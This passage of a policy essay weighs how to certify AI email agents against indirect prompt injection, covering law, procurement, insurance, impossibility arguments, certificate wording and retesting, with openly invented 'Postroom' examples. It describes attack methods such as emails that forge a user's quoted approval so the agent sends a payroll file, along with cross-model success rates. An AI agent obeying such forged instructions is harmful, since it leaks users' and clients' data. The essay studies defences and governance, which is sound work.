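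Other countries have concentrated on penalties, compensation or guidance. An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduces criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards in high-risk systems, Mondaq reports. This gives companies a stronger reason to comply with the AI Act, but testers still need a method for judging whether a safeguard works. In October, the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed treating software and AI systems as products under liability law, including when a later update causes the defect. Singapore's January 2026 framework for governing agents is voluntary.

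### Purchasing conditions

A large customer can act faster than a legislature by requiring an agent to pass a particular test, naming the version and demanding a retest after each major update. The best evidence that purchasing rules can get vendors to take a hard test comes from encryption. US federal agencies have long had to use encryption modules with FIPS 140 validation, and vendors accept the fees, long queues and risk of failure because the certificate lets them sell to the government.

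No comparable rule for prompt injection appears to exist yet. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would come closest. Its standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them when bidding for new work, according to Sabin. Supporters include Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and could benefit from the demand the bill creates. Sabin also notes that AI bills have made little progress in this session of Congress.

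Legal advice on private contracts goes well beyond the terms known to be in use. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) names prompt injection as a risk and discusses provisions that customers already negotiate for other software, such as security standards, audit rights and incident reporting. The law firm notes that an agent's harmful action might count as a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limitation of the technology.

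A contract's definition of a security incident could decide who pays when an agent is hijacked. A vendor could cite the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that language models are "inherently confusable" to argue that the hijacking merely showed a known limitation. A buyer could prevent this by listing the forbidden outcomes, as Postroom's scope statement does, and defining each one as a security incident whatever its cause.

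Vendors may refuse such terms. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the commercial terms of one of the biggest builders of agents now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A government or a large bank might be able to negotiate a better deal, but a firm with ten employees has to accept the terms or buy elsewhere.

Under Warner's draft, large platforms could also set reasonable security standards for the agents that use them and exclude those that fail. A builder whose agent was shut out of the biggest online shops would have a strong reason to get it tested. But many platforms sell their own agents and might use security as an excuse to exclude rivals. The draft would therefore require platforms to publish their standards, explain each refusal to the FTC and give the builder time to fix the problem. The builder could also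 appeal.

### Insurance terms

Cyber insurers could ask applicants for a certificate or offer a discount to those that have one. AIUC links its certificate to the insurance it sells, but there is little evidence that other insurers require a prompt injection test.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion applies however well an agent resists attacks, so it gives customers a reason to use less AI but no reason to choose a certified product.

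Policies without this exclusion may still leave coverage in doubt. If a policy covers unauthorised access, an insurer could object that the stranger in the inbox example never logged in and that the agent used the worker's own permissions. Companies have had similar disputes with insurers over employees who were tricked. In 2018, a US appeals court ruled that the software company Medidata's computer-fraud insurance covered about $4.8 million that employees had sent to a fraudster after receiving faked emails. Medidata had to sue to get that ruling, so a buyer of agents should ask its insurer beforehand to confirm in writing whether such attacks are covered.

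A discount for the builder would probably be too small to matter. If Postroom's builder paid $60,000 a year for insurance and a certificate reduced this by 15% (both figures are invented), it would save $9,000 a year and take about 46 years to recover the first-year cost of about $418,000 per product. Discounts for customers could have more effect. If a thousand customers each saved $500 a year, they would save $500,000 in total, and the builder could recover its costs by charging slightly more for Postroom.

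Insurers have no reason to offer such discounts until they know that certified agents lead to fewer claims, and none appears to have published figures showing this. Predictions that insurers will soon impose security standards on agents therefore remain unconfirmed.

### Should certification be compulsory?

The argument for a legal duty is that buyers can't judge a defence by using it and that many of the victims aren't buyers. Suppose hijackings of Postroom cost an average customer $500 a year and cost that customer's clients, whose files leak, $4,500. A stronger guardrail costing $1,000 a year would halve both losses. It would prevent $2,500 of harm, but the customer would save only $250 and would sensibly decline to buy it. A voluntary certificate wouldn't change this decision, because it would only give the customer better information.

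Mandatory certification also prevents vendors from opting out, but it doesn't ensure honest testing. Gujarat's pollution audits were compulsory, yet auditors reported much more truthfully only after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. If a law required certificates for agents but let each vendor pick its certifier, it would probably create a large market for easy certificates.

Supporters of voluntary schemes say that attacks change too quickly for legislation, and the EU's experience supports them. More than three years after the Commission asked for standards, the cybersecurity standard is still a draft, and legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards weren't ready. In the meantime, a widely used set of fixed attacks stopped working on new frontier models. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), a post for the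 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urges legislators to base AI security rules on best practices, but testers are still working out what the best practice is for agent hijacking.

This is a good argument against writing particular attacks or pass marks into a statute, but a weaker one against a legal duty to undergo testing. A law could require an independent adaptive test and leave the choice of attacks to a body that updates them every quarter. Voluntary schemes also have trouble producing information about the worst products, because the vendors of those products can stay away. However, mistakes do less damage in a voluntary scheme. If a pilot finds that two laboratories can't agree, the organisers can change the method before anyone loses the right to sell a product.

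Liability without certification would let companies choose their own defences and make them pay when those fail. A firm whose agent can only summarise mail wouldn't have to buy a test designed for one that sends payments. American law may already impose some of this liability. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what a company's agents do. A bill that two senators announced in October 2026 would add civil and criminal liability for companies whose agents hack others, according to Dickinson Wright. EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product but compensates only individuals, so a company that loses its payroll file can't claim under it.

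Liability works only if victims discover the harm and prove its cause. In the stronger-guardrail example, the customer would buy the guardrail only if it expected to pay for more than a third of its clients' losses. Clients are unlikely to recover that much when an attack resembles EchoLeak, because they may never learn that a file leaked or which of their suppliers' agents leaked it. The Law Commission's proposals would help only victims who notice the harm. When evidence is exceptionally hard to get, a court could presume that the product was defective unless the producer showed otherwise.

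The case for a legal duty to certify is strongest for agents that hold other people's files or money, and weak for those that can only read and summarise. Even for the first group, governments should wait until comparison rounds have shown that laboratories can distinguish good defences from bad ones. Otherwise the law would force vendors to buy certificates that mean very little. Large buyers can act sooner by writing a test with named attackers, budgets and forbidden outcomes into their next contracts, and can revise it at renewal if the attackers turn out to be too weak.

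## What a certificate can say, and when it should lapse

If attackers can eventually break every defence, a certificate could do harm. A company that would otherwise have kept its agent away from the payroll files might give it access because it is certified, and then lose the files to an attacker. This is the strongest objection to certifying defences, and it rests on arguments that no defence can be complete.

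### Why no defence may ever be complete

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a preprint by a scientist at NIST, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless words, and that a guardrail accepts only statements whose proofs it can check.

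He then considers the statement that no computer program of *n* bits or fewer can print a particular prompt. Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement must be true of some forbidden prompts. If the guardrail could verify it for one of them, somebody could write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until the guardrail confirms the statement for one prompt, then prints that prompt. The program needs a fixed set of steps plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a prompt that no program so short can print. This is a contradiction, so the guardrail can't verify the statement for any prompt.

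Vassilev's proof doesn't establish its conclusion that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The statement that defeats the guardrail is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is hostile. A guardrail can block an email without determining the shortest program that would print it, and a guardrail that blocks every email stops every attack. A second version of the proof, for systems that limit the length of prompts, has the same gap. The conclusion may still be true, and results from attack competitions make it plausible. The proof also gives no method for finding a working prompt and no estimate of how much effort that would take.

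*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a simpler argument that applies directly to email agents. Suppose Postroom reads an email that quotes the office worker as agreeing to send Dana the payroll file. The quotation may be genuine or forged, and the email looks the same either way. If the agent sends the file with probability *p*, it makes a mistake with probability *p* when the quotation is forged and 1 − *p* when it is genuine. The two probabilities always add up to 1, so no value of *p* rules out both theft and the refusal of legitimate work.

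In one experiment, an automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios and got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of the scenarios, most commonly by forging an earlier message from the user. However, the assistant had been instructed to send mail without asking whenever this seemed appropriate, and any unauthorised email counted as a success, even a polite confirmation.

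The theorem applies only if the agent has no way to tell the two situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't prove that every deployment contains such a pair. Postroom could try to tell them apart by searching the worker's sent mail for the quoted message, or by asking her. They argue, though, that attackers can keep inventing new contexts and that each check covers only some of them.

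David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, judges today's language models to be "inherently confusable". This judgement concerns what an attacker can persuade a model to attempt, and he recommends fixed limits on what the agent can do. One is to reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, so that an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't open the payroll file. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

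A fourth argument, the Defense Trilemma, is narrower. According to HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, it covers only filters that respond smoothly to small changes in a prompt and leave harmless prompts usable. HOL, which sells protection for coding agents, notes that the theorem doesn't rule out human review or changes to a system's design.

These arguments are a good reason to reject any certificate of complete protection. But they don't show how much effort a successful attack takes or how much damage it can do, and buyers choosing between two products need to know both. Vassilev himself told NIST that the goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

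### Safes, and attacks that anyone can copy

A burglar with enough time can open any safe, but buyers still find safe ratings useful. For a TL-30 rating, testers attack the safe for 30 minutes without torches or explosives, according to *Cyberspace Underwriters Laboratories*, a proposal to rate computer security in a similar way. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains. Ratings can also exclude parts of the safe. In ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the TL-15 test covers only the door and front face.

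*LPS 1175* (2024), a standard for products that resist intruders, rates each product with a letter from A to H for the tool kit and number of attackers, and a number from 1 to 20 for the minimum delay in minutes. According to Counter Terror Business, an earlier issue assumed that intruders knew everything about the product. A good guardrail test makes the same assumption.

*Cyber Underwriters Lab*, an opinion column published in Communications of the ACM when the Center for Internet Security was new, argues against rating computer security the way safes are rated, by how long they resist attack. One reason is that repeating a known attack takes almost no effort. A burglar has to spend 30 minutes on every safe, but someone who finds an email that gets past an agent's defences can send it to everybody.

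Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 finding an email that hijacks Postroom. The attack costs $50,000 per victim if it works on only one customer, but $50 per victim if it works on 1,000. A defence with the same test result therefore protects each customer less as the product becomes more popular.

Most of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues replayed in other harnesses failed. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the emails that worked best against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on other models. The emails succeeded most often against Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%), followed by GPT-5.2 (89.3%) and GPT-5.4 (63.3%).

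Defenders can copy their work too. A safe-maker would have to replace every door, but Sieve's vendor can protect all its customers with one update. The damage depends largely on how long the attack circulates before that update. If an attacker sends the email to 100 new customers a day and it works on 60 of them, a fix after two days leaves 120 victims and a fix after thirty days leaves 1,800.

So the comparison with safes holds for the effort of finding an attack, which a test can measure. It fails once somebody has found one, because the next attacker doesn't have to repeat that effort. Certifiers of agents, unlike those who label safes, therefore need a quick way to tell buyers that a certificate no longer applies.

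### What the certificate should say

A certificate should claim only what the test supports. It has to name the exact target and give each result with the attackers, their budget and the statistical range. It should also list the exclusions, since few buyers will look for them elsewhere. It should not call the target "secure", because no test can show that.

*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* recommends a similarly limited conclusion that covers only the documented conditions and attack effort and lists the remaining risks. It also recommends separating cases where a control blocked a forbidden action the agent attempted from cases where the agent completed the action. A buyer who plans to loosen a control needs to know how often that control alone prevented a forbidden action.

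Nobody can certify Postroom by combining separate results for Heron and Sieve. Suppose Heron obeys 10% of hostile emails and Sieve misses 5%. Multiplying these gives a combined failure rate of 0.5%, but an email that looks like ordinary business may fool both. If Heron obeys every hostile email that Sieve misses, the true rate is 5%, ten times higher. HOL warns of the same problem in layered defences generally.

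The example below uses invented results for Postroom and an invented attack program, Gimlet 2. The right-hand column shows how a careless or dishonest seller might present the same test.

| | Specimen certificate | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Tested resistance to indirect prompt injection | Certified secure against prompt injection |
| Target | Postroom 3.1 with Heron 2 (snapshot of 3 August 2026) and Sieve 5.2 (rules of 1 September 2026), at factory settings. The agent could read one employee's mail, calendar and files, and send mail to any address without confirmation | Postroom with Sieve |
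| Attackers | Gimlet 2, and 20 paid specialists. They knew the products and could practise on a copy. They could write outside emails, calendar invitations and shared files | Elite hackers |
| Budget | Gimlet 2: 100 attempts per scenario. Specialists: two weeks | Thousands of attacks |
| Forbidden outcomes | Mail or files reach someone the user did not choose; the agent sends a message the user did not request | Not stated |
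| Main result | Within 100 attempts, Gimlet 2 caused a forbidden outcome in 12 of 60 scenarios (20%; 95% range 12–32%), including payroll leaks in 2 of 20 (10%; 3–30%) | Stops 99% of attacks |
| Other results | Specialists broke 17 of 60 scenarios. Of the fixed payloads, 3 of 300 public ones and 11 of 200 secret ones worked | Not stated |
| Usefulness | Completed 86% of legitimate tasks (82–89%), compared with 91% without Sieve; flagged 0.4% of harmless items | No effect on productivity |
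| Requirements met | Gimlet 2 breaks no more than 12 of 60 scenarios and 2 of 20 payroll scenarios; the agent completes at least 80% of legitimate tasks | Exceeds the highest standards |
| Exclusions | Misleading summaries; text the user pastes in; instructions in pictures or sound; hijacked colleagues' accounts; dishonest users; conventional break-ins; other versions or settings | None listed |
| Tester | The certifier chose the laboratory at random and paid it from a pool of builders' fees | Independently tested |
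| Validity | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027, unless the certifier suspends it. Check the public register before relying on it | Certified 2026 |
| Warning | Other attackers may do better. This certificate does not mean that Postroom is secure | Peace of mind for your business |

Several claims in the misleading version are true: Postroom stopped 99% of the public payloads, the laboratory ran thousands of attacks, and the test was independent. The seller misleads mainly by quoting the result for the easiest attacks and leaving out the budget.

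The certifier should therefore control what the builder can quote. Few advertisements have room for thirteen rows, so the contract could require one fixed sentence: "In a 2026 test, attackers who were allowed 100 attempts per scenario made Postroom 3.1 leak information or send unrequested mail in 12 of 60 scenarios." Many builders would rather leave the result out of their advertisements, which is better than advertising the 99% figure.

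### Pass or fail, grades or a full profile

Buyers can use a pass or fail result without any training, but chance can change which result a product gets. Postroom leaked payroll data twice, the most its limit allowed. An agent with a true leak rate of 20%, twice the limit, would still pass a test of 20 scenarios about 21% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 5% would fail about 8% of the time. If the test had 140 payroll scenarios and allowed 14 leaks, the agent with the 20% rate would pass less than 1% of the time.

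Grades show differences between products that pass. An agent's grade could follow the pattern of LPS 1175, with a letter for the attackers' skill and knowledge and a number for their attempts. Suppose C10 means that attackers of type C break no more than 10% of scenarios within ten attempts. Gimlet 2 broke 4 of 60 scenarios (7%) within ten attempts, so Postroom would get a C10. But the 95% range for that result goes up to 16%. If the certifier required the whole range to be below 10%, Postroom would get only a C1, because its range after a single attempt goes up to 9%. The grade should also include a year, since the best available attackers in 2027 will probably be stronger than those in 2026.

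A published profile contains the most information but is the hardest to use. A bank can work out what a 10% payroll result means for its own files, but a bakery will probably look only for the word "certified".

A new scheme should combine a few pass marks, which keep out the worst products, with a full profile on the register for anyone who wants to compare the rest. It should not award grades yet, because a product's grade would depend too much on which laboratory tested it. In the invented comparison round, one laboratory broke 8 scenarios in Postroom and another broke 21.

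### Changes that require a new test

A certificate should expire even if the product hasn't changed, because attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 70% to 82% of scenarios when three weaker models attacked it, but in only 31% when Gemini 4 Argon attacked it, also with 150 attempts. A certificate based on the weaker attackers would have been badly out of date as soon as criminals could use a model as capable as Argon. One year is a reasonable limit, but it is a compromise between how fast attackers improve and how much testing costs, and nobody has the data to calculate the ideal period.

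Some changes should end or limit the certificate sooner. In the table, a short retest repeats the secret set, the adaptive program and the legitimate tasks, but has no human round.

| Change to Postroom | What the certifier requires |
|---|---|
| New version or snapshot of Heron | Short retest before the certificate covers it |
| New tool, wider permissions or a new kind of content to read | Full test, because this is a different target |
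| Fewer tools or narrower permissions | A check that the new limits work, plus the legitimate tasks |
| New standing instructions, or memory between sessions switched on | Short retest |
| New detection model in Sieve, or a new threshold | Short retest |
| New detection rules in Sieve | Notice to the certifier, then a check in the next monthly sample |
| Changes to appearance that don't affect what the display loads | Notice only |

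Even security improvements should require a retest, because they can make an agent more vulnerable to some attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Llama 3.3 70B on emails that falsely claimed the user had authorised a reply. The ordinary model sent unauthorised mail in 54.0% of cases, and SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection, did so in 88.2%.

Small changes to instructions can also matter a lot. When a colleague's email combined an authorised task with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider, GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of scenarios. It never did so after the user added that outside messages needed approval. Memory can have a large effect too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated, but only 7.0% when it could see earlier legitimate requests. An attacker who shaped those earlier exchanges might raise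 the figure instead.

Changes to Sieve's detection rules should be treated less strictly because its vendor may make them every day. If each change had to wait for a laboratory to test it, customers would remain exposed to attacks that the vendor already knew how to stop.

### Monthly samples

Between full tests, the certifier needs a cheap way to notice that a product has got worse. AIUC-1's quarterly retests do this, but an agent can change a lot in three months.

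Once a month, on a random date, the laboratory could run 40 payloads from the secret set on a purchased copy of Postroom, five times each. At the original rate of 5.5%, about two of the 40 should work. The laboratory could investigate whenever six or more work. If the payloads succeed or fail independently, an unchanged Postroom would then cause a false alarm about once every four years.

If the rate has risen to 25%, the sample will detect the change 96% of the time. If it has only doubled to 11%, the chance of detection is 27% in any one month and 62% over three months, so the method may take months to catch a milder failure. At the earlier assumed price of $0.50 a run, the 200 runs cost about $100, plus labour.

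### When somebody finds a new attack

The column in Communications of the ACM raises the question of what should happen to a product's rating when somebody publishes a successful attack on it. For Postroom, one new successful attack doesn't contradict the certificate, which already reports that attackers broke 12 of 60 scenarios. The certifier should suspend the certificate if the new attack makes the published results wrong, which the laboratory can check by trying the attack in all 60 scenarios. Gimlet 2 broke only one of them at the first attempt, so if anyone with a copy of the new email can break 24 at the first attempt, buyers can no longer rely on the certificate. The certifier should also suspend it if criminals are already using the attack successfully, or if the builder has changed the product without giving notice.

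A suspension has to reach people who have already bought the product. The register should show the date, the affected versions, the general kind of attack and a precaution customers can take, such as switching on confirmation before the agent sends anything. The builder's website should load its badge from the certifier's server, so the badge changes on the same day. The builder should also have to write to its customers within two days.

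Announcing a suspension alerts attackers to a weakness. If nobody seems to be using the attack, the certifier could wait up to three days after reproducing it to announce the suspension, while the builder prepares a precaution. A longer delay would leave customers relying on a certificate that the certifier knows is wrong. The certifier can withhold the technical details until the 60-day limit that applies to other failures.

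Suspension ends when a repaired version passes a retest. The certifier should withdraw the certificate if the builder misses the repair deadline, hides a change or keeps using misleading advertisements. Withdrawn certificates should stay on the register, because later buyers may want to know how often a builder has lost one.

### One year on the register

The following invented year includes two updates to Heron and one new attack.

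| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The certifier issues the certificate | Valid |
| 15 February 2027 | Heron's developer announces Heron 2.1 and keeps the old snapshot available | Valid for the old snapshot only |
| 22 March | Postroom passes a short retest with Heron 2.1, and the builder moves its customers over | Valid for both |
| 10 June | A researcher reports an email that forges a quotation from the user | Valid |
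| 11 June | The laboratory breaks 24 of 60 scenarios with it at the first attempt | Valid; the builder prepares a precaution |
| 14 June | The certifier tells customers to switch on confirmation before sending | Suspended |
| 26 July | Postroom 3.2, which checks quotations against the user's sent mail, passes a retest with new variants of the attack | Valid for version 3.2 |
| 2 September | Heron's developer changes the model without notice | Valid on the register, wrongly |
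| 8 September | In the monthly sample, 9 of 40 payloads work | Valid; under investigation |
| 10 September | The developer admits the change | Suspended |
| 24 September | The builder returns to the Heron 2.1 snapshot, and the laboratory confirms it | Valid |
| 30 November | The certificate reaches its end date | Expired, unless Postroom has passed a new full test |

The register showed a valid certificate on 309 of the 365 days, but it was wrong for eight days in September. The monthly sample happened to come six days after the silent update. With worse luck, the gap could have been several weeks, which is a good reason for the builder's contract to forbid such updates. The builder would have to start the next full test by late summer to get the result before the end date.

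The register should list the dates of completed samples as well as suspensions. Otherwise, some buyers may conclude that a product with two suspensions is worse than one with none, which would be unfair unless the certifier checks both equally often.

The first-year budget for 15 products didn't include any of these retests. If each product needs two a year and each retest takes one tester three weeks, the laboratories need another 90 weeks of testers' time. Each tester has 36 weeks available, so this would take two and a half more testers and cost about $550,000, or $37,000 per product.

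### Should a certificate reduce the holder's liability?

A safe harbour rule protects a company from some legal consequences if it has met a stated standard. Senator Warner's draft bill contains a mild version, a presumption in favour of certified agents.

The main argument for a safe harbour is that builders need a reason to take a test they may fail in public. Legal protection could be worth far more to them than an insurance discount. It may also be fairer. If Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian are right, some forged emails will fool any agent that is still useful, so a successful attack doesn't prove the builder was careless. A judge who doesn't know the field could use the certificate as evidence of what a careful builder would have done.

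The case against immunity is that the losses would fall on someone else. Suppose Postroom's builder expects to pay $400,000 a year for hijackings, and an extra check costing $50,000 would reduce this by $150,000. The builder would buy the check if it were liable, but with full immunity it would save nothing by doing so, and customers and their clients would lose the extra $150,000 each year. Immunity would also make an easy certificate more valuable, so builders would put more pressure on certifiers to lower their pass marks. Postroom's certificate records that the payroll file leaked in 2 of 20 scenarios, so it doesn't justify excusing the builder from paying for later leaks.

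Full immunity is therefore a bad idea, but a narrower protection is worth trying. A certificate could protect its holder from fines and punitive damages without limiting victims' claims for compensation. The protection should cover only the certified version and settings, attacks within the stated scope, and periods when the certificate is valid. A builder that knows about a working attack and doesn't report it should lose the protection. In the June incident, Postroom's builder would compensate customers whose files a thief had already taken, but would face no fine for thefts before the researcher's report. If it had withheld that report, it could be fined for every later theft.
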